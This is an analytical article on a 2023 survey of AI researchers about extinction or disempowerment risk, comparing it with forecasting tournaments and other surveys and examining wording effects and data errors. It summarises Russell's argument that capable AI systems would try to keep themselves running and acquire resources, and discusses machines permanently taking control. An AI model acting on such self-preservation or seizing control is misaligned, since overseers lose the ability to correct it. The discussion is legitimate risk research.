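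If changing the wording can double the median or the mean, we can't tell from the survey whether researchers think the risk is 5% or 10%. The survey does show that the typical respondent thought the risk was small but well above zero. Katja Grace makes a similarly limited claim in the AI Impacts FAQ, that the median view is *at least* a 5% chance of extinction or something similar. She reasons that the control and 100-year questions cover only part of the risk, so the total can't be lower than the answers to them.

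### Extinction and disempowerment are different outcomes

The direct questions combine two outcomes that many people would want to separate: human extinction and disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, perhaps because machines run governments and the economy. A respondent who answered 10% could have meant 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse.

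Grace explains in the FAQ that AI Impacts wanted to include every scenario that effectively ends humanity, even if some people survive. She concedes that the answers don't show how much probability respondents gave to literal extinction, and there is some evidence that the share is low. Some respondents mentioned other catastrophes in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about issues other than extinction.

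She also accepts that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead, because extinction and disempowerment may bring different causes to mind. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for example, gives the 14.4% from the 100-year question as researchers' mean estimate of "extinction risk", without mentioning disempowerment.

The answers still matter, though this objection limits what anyone can conclude from them about extinction. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing either outcome may not need to know how respondents divided their 5% between the two. The distinction matters much more to someone who thinks permanent disempowerment could be tolerable, or who wants to compare the survey with forecasts of how many people will die.

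### Does 5% mean 5%?

People who rarely work with small probabilities may write 5% when they mean "very unlikely". If they think only in whole percentages, they may not consider answers such as 0.01%.

In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. The group with the lower estimates first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". A reduction of that size would turn a 5% risk into roughly 1 in 20 million.

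Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers might be open to a similar effect, but they think that expertise and training in mathematics may reduce it. In the FAQ, Grace gives several further reasons to doubt that respondents meant something tiny:

- A person who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and wants a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%, not 5%.
- Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more. It would be strange if these people also meant tiny chances, and just as strange if they meant what they wrote while hardly anyone really believed in a risk of around 5%.
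- As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and the lower answers are not necessarily the more accurate ones.
- People who have thought a lot about the subject should have come across other unlikely events and lowered their estimates. Respondents who had thought more about it gave similar or somewhat higher answers, although the article's figures on this conflict with one another.

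The first two reasons are good evidence against the idea that 5% really means one in 20 million, but weaker evidence against the milder objection that respondents rounded up. A respondent who would say 2% or 3% after careful thought might well answer 5%, and if many people did this, the true median could be half the published one.

The experiment by Karger and colleagues doesn't show which answers to trust, because it changed both the examples and the form of the answer, and examples can distort judgement. We know how often lightning kills people because it happens every year, but there is no such record for advanced AI, so the lightning example of 1 in 300,000 may lower people's answers for no good reason. A future survey could measure this effect by asking all the AI researchers for percentages and showing the lightning example to a random half of them.

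### What other groups have said

The main comparison is with a forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues ran from June to October 2022. The participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and existential risk in general. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the chance that it would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of all people die within five years.

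In May and June 2026, the LEAP panel answered a similar question about catastrophe for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Group | Outcome caused by AI | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
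| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Catastrophe by 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Catastrophe by 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 2% |

The survey's 5% agrees reasonably well with the median of 3% among the tournament's AI experts. There were only about 30 of these experts, and Grace and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 10% for that median. The tournament also used a narrower outcome, extinction, which it defined as a population below 5,000. Unlike the survey, it would not have counted a world in which machines had permanently taken control without killing anyone.

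The difference from the superforecasters is too large to be chance, since the interval for their median is only 0.1% to 0.75%. The narrower definition could explain some of it, but the tournament's AI experts used the same definition and gave a median eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Superforecasters also gave lower estimates for human extinction from any cause by 2100, with a median of 1% compared with 6% for the experts, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

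There are reasons to prefer each group. The superforecasters had months to discuss the questions and more practice with small probabilities, while survey respondents typically spent about 16 minutes on the whole survey. But people who forecast well on questions that resolve within a year or two may not do as well on questions about the end of the century, and superforecasters have recently underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts have.

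The tournament's experts were not fully independent of AI Impacts' surveys, either. Their background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. Anyone who started from that list would have ended up with an estimate close to those in the earlier surveys.

The speed of AI progress appears to be a large part of the disagreement about risk, since the LEAP panel's median was five times as high for a world of rapid progress as for one of slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, much like HLMI. Even for that scenario, the median LEAP expert gave a catastrophe by 2100 a slightly lower chance than the tournament's AI experts had in 2022. But the two groups differ, since LEAP includes economists and policy researchers.

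Grace and colleagues also mention a 2022 survey of 327 natural language processing researchers. Thirty-six percent agreed it was plausible that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The result can't be compared directly with the 5% figure, because someone could call an event plausible whether they gave it a 1% or a 30% chance, but it does show that researchers outside AI Impacts' surveys share the concern.

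People who sought out the subject gave far higher estimates. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put an adapted version of the general question to the audience of a Harvard talk in March 2026, where Soares presented his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median's rise looks larger because it could move only from one broad range to the next.

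Audience members had chosen to attend an event about extinction and were told to assume that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded, so their answers are weak evidence of what AI researchers think. Even before the talk, their median answer was about ten times that of the 2023 survey, which shows how much the answers of a strongly self-selected group can differ.

Kauk asked 241 AI language models the general question, word for word, in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. This narrow range is not evidence that the models' answers are correct, because some of the models may have been repeating the results of surveys like this one. Their training data probably included published estimates, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

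## What worried them, and what did they want done?

Respondents worried most about false information, which 86 percent said deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next thirty years. They ranked AI systems with the wrong goals well below it. Most wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but respondents disagreed about whether AI progress should speed up or slow down.

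### Eleven scenarios

For each of eleven scenarios, 1,345 respondents rated their concern as none, a little, substantial or extreme. The table keeps the order of the chart by Grace and colleagues, from most to least extreme concern. They give exact percentages for six scenarios and report only that the share was above 30% for the other five. None of those five is among the top five, so their shares can't be higher than 71%.

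| Scenario over the next thirty years | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality by favoring certain individuals | 71% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
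| Bias in AI systems makes unjust situations worse | 30–71% |
| A powerful AI system with wrongly set goals causes a catastrophe | 30–71% |
| People spend less time with other humans and more with AI | 30–71% |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce the human role in decisions | 30–71% |
| Near-full automation makes people struggle to find meaning | 30–71% |

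At least six of the eleven scenarios worried more than half of respondents. The five that worried the most respondents are mostly about what people might do with AI, or how AI might harm society while working as intended. The two scenarios about AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh and tenth.

Earlier questions about extinction probably didn't shape these ratings. According to AI Impacts, half of all respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction, even as an example.

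But every scenario on the list was a bad one. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, told Scientific American that the survey concentrated on how much people should worry. Respondents who expected AI to do far more good than harm could not say so in this question, though they could in the one about the overall impact of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

### What does "concern" measure?

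Grace and colleagues say their results can't show whether respondents were concerned about a harm because they thought it was likely, because they thought it would be terrible, or both.

Suppose a respondent thinks deepfakes have a 95% chance of doing one unit of harm, and an AI with the wrong goals has a 5% chance of doing 1,000 units. The expected harm is 0.95 units from deepfakes and 50 from the AI, so a respondent who multiplied probability by severity would worry far more about the AI, while one who worried mainly about what will probably happen would worry more about deepfakes. The ranking is therefore consistent with the median estimate of 5% or 10% for extinction or disempowerment, but it suggests that many respondents gave a lot of weight to likelihood, or thought a catastrophe was much less likely within thirty years than in the long run.

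The thirty-year limit probably also reduced concern about automation. Adamczewski calculated from respondents' forecasts that full automation of labor had only a 20% chance of happening by 2051. "Near-full" automation could come sooner, but many respondents may have seen it as a problem for later generations.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. Grace and colleagues compare the 47% who worried about people becoming economically powerless with two American polls from 2023, in which 50% and 68% were concerned about unemployment from AI. They suggest that people worry less about more extreme scenarios because these seem less likely. That fits the survey's lower figure but not the difference between the polls, where more people were concerned about "mass unemployment" (68%) than about the replacement of jobs (50%).

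A later study asked about likelihood and severity separately. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had 272 experts estimate how likely 24 risks were to cause harm of different sizes within five years. The experts answered in three rounds in late 2025, and could read each other's reasons and revise their estimates in between. Assuming no new measures against AI risks, they expected the most severe harm from these five:

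- AI systems with dangerous capabilities
- competition between developers or states
- weapons and cyberattacks
- centralization of power
- false information

False information is also on this list, so experts worry about more than how common it is. But AI with dangerous capabilities came joint first for severity, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm. That category covers deliberate misuse, AI systems with the wrong goals and malfunction, so its ranking doesn't show that the experts worried more about wrong goals than the 2023 respondents did. "Catastrophic" was also a fairly low bar, because it included financial losses above $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause, as well as more than a million deaths.

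### What did another large survey find?

The University College London survey is closer in size and population. O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents to choose from a list of ways AI could negatively affect people's lives. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 77% chose misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent, 59% cybercrime and 47% less social interaction. Misinformation came first in both surveys, although the UCL survey asked what AI *could* do and the 2023 survey asked how much concern a scenario deserved.

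No answer dominated the London team's open question about people's main worry:

| Main worry, in respondents' own words | Share |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Alignment and control of AI | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

The share for existential risk is small partly because the categories are narrow. The AI Impacts questions on extinction and disempowerment would cover the last row, the existential risk row and much of the row on alignment and control. Together, these three rows make up as much as 8.4% of answers, about the same as misinformation, though the total could be lower because the team could put one answer in several categories. Only a small minority raised any one of the worries, including these.

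### Should society give safety research more priority?

The survey defined AI safety research as work "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at making them more capable. When asked how much society should prioritize it compared with the current level, 34% of the 1,329 who answered said "much more", 36% "more", 22% "about the same", 6% "less" and 2% "much less", according to AI Impacts.

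The share who wanted safety research prioritized more or much more was 70%, compared with 68% in 2022 and 49% in 2016. Only 167 people answered in 2016, so that figure has a margin of error of about eight points, but the rise since then is much larger. Nearly all of the increase came before ChatGPT. The change may understate how far opinion moved, because the question asked about priority relative to the current level. Safety research had grown since 2016, so respondents who wanted "more" in 2023 were asking for an increase from a higher level.

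The definition came with examples of what safety research might include:

- making machine learning algorithms easier for people to understand
- studying long-term existential risks
- formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification
- policy research on how to maximize the public benefits of AI

The survey tested whether the examples affected the answers by showing a random half of respondents a fifth example, about finding and reducing bias in AI models. If many people cared about fairness but thought of "AI safety" as a campaign about extinction, the extra example should have raised support.

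The example made no detectable difference. The two groups' averages were 0.03 standard deviations apart, and if the example had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time (p = .564). With about 665 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but probably not one larger than about a seventh of a step on the five-step scale.

The breadth of the definition may still matter, because the definition was already broad without the fifth example. Someone who dismissed extinction as science fiction could want more research on interpreting algorithms or on public policy. Broad wording probably explains part of the 70%, so that figure can't be read as support for research on extinction in particular. The wording can't explain the rise since 2016, because respondents in 2016 and 2022 saw the same definition and four examples.

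Agreeing was also easy because the question didn't mention cost or require respondents to say whether the money should come from other AI research, other public spending or companies. A better test would be to ask about each kind of safety research separately and have respondents divide a fixed budget.

### Russell's argument about wrong goals

Another set of questions concerned a single safety problem. Respondents read Stuart Russell's 2014 argument about AI that does what people ask for and not what they want. He was not worried that machines would become conscious, but that they would become very good at making decisions that serve their goals. He gave two reasons why this could go wrong:

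1. The goal people give a system may not match human values, which are very hard to specify.
2. Any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task.

Russell then explained that a small omission from a system's goal can matter a great deal, because a system whose goal depends on only some of the things it can affect will often push the others to extremes. For example, if a factory controller's goal includes output but not pollution, and each extra ton of pollution allows slightly more output, the controller has no reason to stop polluting before it reaches a physical limit. Russell compared this to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold.

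Respondents rated the problem in three ways:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is it an important problem? (1,322 answers) | Among the most important in the field 13%, very important 41%, moderately important 32%, not important 9%, not a real problem 5% |
| How hard is it compared with other problems in AI? (1,274) | Much harder 21%, harder 36%, as hard 30%, easier 10%, much easier 3% |
| How valuable is it to work on today, compared with other problems in AI? (1,321) | Much more valuable 9%, more valuable 22%, as valuable 39%, less valuable 22%, much less valuable 8% |

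Of the respondents, 54% called the alignment problem very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems. But only 31% thought it was more valuable to work on today than other problems, and 30% thought it was less valuable. Respondents rated the problem as more important, more urgent and harder than respondents did in 2016.

### Why wouldn't an important problem be more valuable to work on?

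This is partly because the question about importance didn't require a comparison. A respondent could call Russell's problem very important and say the same of ten others. Only the top answer, "among the most important problems in the field", involved comparing it with other problems, and 13% chose that. Given this, 31% is not especially low.

Difficulty could also lower the value of working on the problem. The value of a year's research is roughly the problem's importance multiplied by the progress that year is likely to bring. A researcher who saw no promising approach could reasonably prefer a less important problem that they could solve.

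The word "today" may also have affected the answers. Respondents' combined forecast put HLMI 24 years away, and some may have thought that researchers would learn more by waiting until they could study systems closer to the ones Russell describes. The argument for starting early is that a hard problem takes longer to solve, and this argument is especially strong if AI advances faster than expected, as it has on several of the 39 tasks.

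These answers can be reconciled with the 70% who wanted more safety research. That question covered many kinds of work and was about society's priorities, while for Russell's problem, respondents compared it with the rest of AI, including their own research. A robotics researcher might want governments to spend more on safety without thinking Russell's problem is a better use of a colleague's time than robotics.

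### Faster or slower?

The survey asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future". Of the 675 who answered, 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster".

In total, 35% of respondents preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster progress, a difference well within the margin of error. About 80% chose the current speed or one only somewhat slower or faster. Among those who wanted a large change, three times as many favored speeding up as slowing down.

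If these 675 people were typical of all respondents, at least half of those who wanted more safety research did not prefer slower progress.

Respondents were also asked to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. That assumption removes the common objection that a cautious company or country would fall behind if it slowed down. Some of the 35% might therefore oppose a slowdown that applied only to their own country.

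Later surveys that worded the question differently found more support for restraint. In the London survey, four in ten respondents disagreed that AI should be developed "as quickly as possible" and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew. But a person can reject the fastest possible development and still want progress to be faster than it is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. Opinion may well have moved since 2023, but the 2023 question was about all AI progress and didn't offer stopping as an answer, so the gap between 35% and "more than half" doesn't measure the change.

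In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argue that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked for the *ability* to control the pace, not for an immediate slowdown. Because people chose whether to sign, the statement doesn't show how common the view is among their colleagues.

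### Are other people's concerns a misunderstanding?

Many respondents had worries of their own but thought other people's came largely from misunderstanding AI research. Asked how far such misunderstandings account for "people's concerns about future risks from AI", 11% of 671 respondents said "almost entirely", 44% "to a large extent", 29% "somewhat", 15% "not much" and 2% "hardly at all". The top two answers together made up 55%, slightly less than the 59% in 2022.

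The question didn't say which people or which concerns. Grace and colleagues suggest that the answers may reflect a belief that the general public misunderstands AI. A respondent could have been thinking of films about robot uprisings and still have been extremely concerned about deepfakes. Others may have meant colleagues who warn about extinction. The 55% therefore doesn't measure how many researchers dismiss any particular risk.

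UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) found a similar attitude in the London survey. Its respondents tended to hold a "deficit model" of the public, the idea that people distrust a technology because they don't know enough about it. But a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the British public's main concerns well, because the researchers shared them. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

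Lack of knowledge may also make some experts less worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey of AI experts, found that many knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about AI safety may have made experts more worried, or experts who were already worried may have been more likely to study it.

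## Did region, seniority or thought about AI risk change the answers?

Region made the clearest difference. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner than others, and gave higher median probabilities both to extremely good outcomes and to human extinction or disempowerment. Seniority made little detectable difference. It is harder to tell whether respondents who had thought more about AI risk were more worried, because two tables in the paper contradict each other.

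### Where respondents had studied

As a group, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents did. This is unlikely to be chance, because in all three surveys people who had studied in Asia also expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America. In 2016, the Asian group expected it in 30 years and the North American group in 74. That 44-year gap isn't directly comparable with the 11-year gap, which is between Asia and all other regions combined.

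Eleven years is less than the 17-year difference between the two ways of asking the question, and small compared with the disagreement among individuals. The middle 70% of respondents gave answers from 7 to 50 years for an even chance of HLMI. Many respondents may not have known how far apart they were. Of the 671 asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and only 10% "a lot".

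The table gives the median answers by region and employer. The first five columns of figures come from the question about HLMI's overall impact, and the last comes from the direct questions about extinction or disempowerment.

| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied in Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
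| Studied in North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Studied elsewhere | 10% | 25% | 20% | 17.5% | 5% | 5% (Europe only) |
| Industry | 12.75% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Academia | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 5% |

The Asian group gave more weight than everyone else to both good outcomes and less to "on balance bad", and its median for "extremely bad" was the same. It was more pessimistic only on the direct questions, where a small difference in opinion is enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

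Nobody has tested why region matters, but one possible explanation is that respondents share the general attitude to AI in the country where they grew up. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of people in China and 39% in the United States thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. Such optimism might explain the earlier dates and the higher chance of extremely good outcomes, but not the higher chance of extinction.

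Expecting HLMI earlier could slightly raise a respondent's extinction estimate, because the direct questions didn't tell respondents to assume that HLMI would exist. The overall-impact question did, and the regional difference in the worst outcome disappears in its answers. But an 11-year difference in expected dates should matter little to a probability that covers a century or more.

The groups may also differ in age or in the kind of AI they work on. "Asia" here refers to where a person earned their first degree, and many researchers who studied in China or India now work in the United States. Some respondents may have understood a phrase such as "severe disempowerment" differently because they read it in a second language.

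People in Asia were somewhat less likely to take part, so the survey slightly underweights their views. They made up about 39% of those whose region appears in the HLMI analysis. Raising that share to correct for their lower response rate would bring the 2047 date forward by only about a year.

Where respondents published made almost no difference to when they expected HLMI. For full automation of labor, the forecasts of NeurIPS and ICML authors differed from the others' by 6.3 years, a small gap for a date nearly a century away.

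### Seniority, employer and gender

If junior researchers were responsible for the survey's results on extinction, senior ones should be much less worried. AI Impacts compared the shares who gave an extremely bad outcome from HLMI at least a 5% chance:

| Group | Share giving at least a 5% chance |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
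| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started a PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started a PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% |

Highly cited researchers were about as worried as everyone else, but the share who were worried fell steadily with time in the field, to 48.0% among people with at least 20 years' experience. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years. If about half had at least five years' experience, the share among newer people must have been around 61%.

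Long-serving researchers may be more sceptical because they remember earlier predictions about AI that failed. Newer ones may have chosen the field because they already expected AI to become very powerful. The decline could also be partly due to chance. Grace and colleagues don't give the sizes of these groups, and the most senior groups are probably small. If 25 people had 20 or more years in the field, for example, the 48.0% would have a margin of error of about 20 points.

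Neither citations nor time in the field had a statistically significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI, but this is weak evidence that seniority makes no difference. Each of the four citation groups and four time-in-field groups had only 36 to 65 people, while the three main regional groups had 414 to 624. An average from 60 people is about three times as uncertain as one from 600, so the test could easily have missed a gap as large as the regional one.

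Industry researchers gave slightly higher medians than academics for the two good outcomes, and the same medians for the other three and for extinction or disempowerment. Industry researchers were less likely to take part, but because the two groups' medians on risk were the same, giving industry answers more weight would hardly change those results. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes than men, both good and bad, but the paper gives no figures for this difference.

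### Two tables that can't both be right

The survey asked how much thought respondents had given to the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". Grace and colleagues compared 621 people who answered "very little" or "a little" with 1,113 who answered "a lot" or "a great deal". In one table they report how many in each group gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely good or extremely bad outcome from HLMI. In another they report medians for people who had thought more and less. The two sets of figures don't fit together:

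| Outcome | How much thought | Share giving more than 10% | Median | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | Little | 68% | 10% | No |
| Extremely good | A lot | 41% | 15% | No |
| Extremely bad | Little | 34% | 5% | Yes |
| Extremely bad | A lot | 71% | 5% | No |

If 71% of a group gave more than 10%, the group's median must be above 10%, so it can't be 5%. The figures for extremely good outcomes are also inconsistent. A median of 15% means at least half the group gave 15% or more, which is impossible if only 41% gave more than 10%.

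The 71% is almost certainly wrong. The article might have defined "more" and "less" thought differently in the two tables, but the figure also conflicts with the results for the whole sample. It would mean that about 790 people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. Adding 34% of those who had thought little brings the total to about 1,000, but only about 1,020 of the 2,704 respondents gave 10% or more. The other 20 or so would have to include everyone who answered exactly 10%, a popular round number, and everyone who gave a higher chance among the 970 or so who had thought a moderate amount or didn't say.

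Swapping the first table's two columns would remove both conflicts about extremely good outcomes. But the 71% would then belong to people who had thought little about AI risk, whose median was also 5%. A swap would also reverse the finding, so even its direction is uncertain.

The error appears in the tables of the January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues and again in the journal version, and AI Impacts' results page lists no correction. A recount of the public, anonymized answers could settle the matter. Until someone publishes one, the 71% is not reliable evidence that thinking about AI makes researchers more worried.

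The journal article relies on this comparison when discussing whether respondents who wrote 5% really meant a tiny probability. It argues that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, and cites the appendix with these tables.

The direct questions about extinction or disempowerment are better evidence. The median was 9% among people who had thought a lot or a great deal, and 5% among those who had thought little or very little. Few people answer exactly 9%, so about half of the first group probably gave 10% or more. Across all respondents and all three wordings, about 46% did. If the first group made up about two-fifths of the sample, as it did on the overall-impact question, then about 44% of everyone else gave 10% or more. On this estimate, the difference between the first group and everyone else was around six percentage points, far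 less than the gap between 71% and 34%.

### Does thought cause worry, or worry cause thought?

Even a real difference wouldn't show that thinking about AI risk made people more worried. The views of those who have thought most about it deserve extra weight if people find the arguments more convincing as they learn more, but not if worried people just spend more time on the subject. Grace and colleagues mention both possibilities and say it isn't clear how to interpret the result.

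The answers also measure interest more than knowledge. On the survey form, "a lot" meant "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic", which could describe someone who had read a few articles.

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* comes closer to measuring knowledge. Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk. One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.)

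People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated", but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. A larger difference appeared for "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Of those who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. But only about 26 people knew the term that well, so the 15% is about four people.

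Field's way of finding participants makes these results harder to interpret. He emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded. Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS. He also contacted about 100 PhD students, some 20 of his LinkedIn contacts and members of an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. The fellowship supplied most of the safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample.

These safety researchers, perhaps ten people, could account for much of the link between knowledge and concern. They averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, where 1 means strongly disagree and 5 means strongly agree. Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Those averages imply a correlation of about −0.4 between being a safety researcher and agreeing with the statement, which is stronger than the correlation with knowing the term. Safety researchers know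 the vocabulary of their field, and many probably joined it because they were worried.

Field thinks much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. But his most concerned participants were also slightly less familiar with the machine learning terms. A correlation with knowledge isn't enough to show who is right. If it were, this one would favour the sceptics.

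He also ran a small experiment that could, in principle, separate cause from effect. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading a randomly chosen passage. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and one of these was the Stuart Russell argument that the AI Impacts survey also used. The fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

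Reading for a few minutes is also very different from thinking about a subject for years. The audience at the 2026 Harvard talk on extinction became somewhat more worried after about an hour of arguments for worrying, but they had chosen to attend. Neither study included the best arguments against worrying, which anyone who thinks about the subject for long will also come across. A fairer test would randomly assign a larger group of researchers to read both sides, one side or neither, and ask them again months later.

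## How much weight can the forecasts bear?

The survey's dates and probabilities deserve only modest weight as predictions. Grace and colleagues see signs that their respondents "are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we asked". The answers are better evidence of what AI researchers believed in 2023, and even better evidence of how those beliefs had changed since 2022.

### Are AI researchers good forecasters?

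Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubts most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Nobody asked them to back up their predictions, and he would rather fund research that assesses each risk and benefit. Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University, who writes about the ethics of human extinction, told New Scientist in January 2024 that surveys like this "don't have a good track record". OODA Loop's summary of the article also mentions a 2012 study in which experts' long-run predictions about AI were no more accurate than the public's.

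Grace and colleagues largely accept the point about expertise. They cite research in which subject experts forecast poorly, and claim only that people who know the technology are among the best placed to make educated guesses. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace adds that guessing is unavoidable, because a government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it already relies on some view of the benefits and harms. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. But she wants readers to treat the numbers as rough estimates that need closer analysis, which is similar to what Dietterich wants.

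Formal models don't clearly forecast better than human judgement. Grace and colleagues list five model-based forecasts of human-level or transformative AI. One, which estimates the computing required from comparisons with biological brains, gives a median date of 2052. The others give 2064, two dates after 2100 and one after 3000. Forecasts based on judgement, including the survey's own for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), mostly fall between 2031 and 2060.

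### How have expert forecasts fared so far?

The best comparison of experts with other forecasters comes from the 2022 tournament on existential risk. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how participants did. Four of the questions were about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

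| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the other group did. All four results came from better language models, so they aren't four independent tests.

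The experts' lead disappears when other subjects are included. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the price was $7.50. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields. That tendency would have made their AI forecasts more accurate from 2022 to 2025, but it would make them less accurate in a period when AI progress stalled.

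Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, which counts against the 2012 finding, at least for forecasts a few years ahead. But the typical individual did worse than a simple formula that extended the existing trend.

In the 18 months of forecasts that Todd scored, AI experts again underestimated progress by less than superforecasters and the public did. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says that expecting their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have worked pretty well. He had an interest in this result because he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he also reports his own misses. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% a year before that deadline and 94% by September 2026.

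Some forecasters avoided this mistake. Epoch AI scored the predictions that 421 people made for 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. They differed greatly from AI Impacts' respondents. Most were early in their careers, half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave HLMI more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
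|---|---|---|
| Machine learning engineering (RE-Bench, where 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Computer security contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
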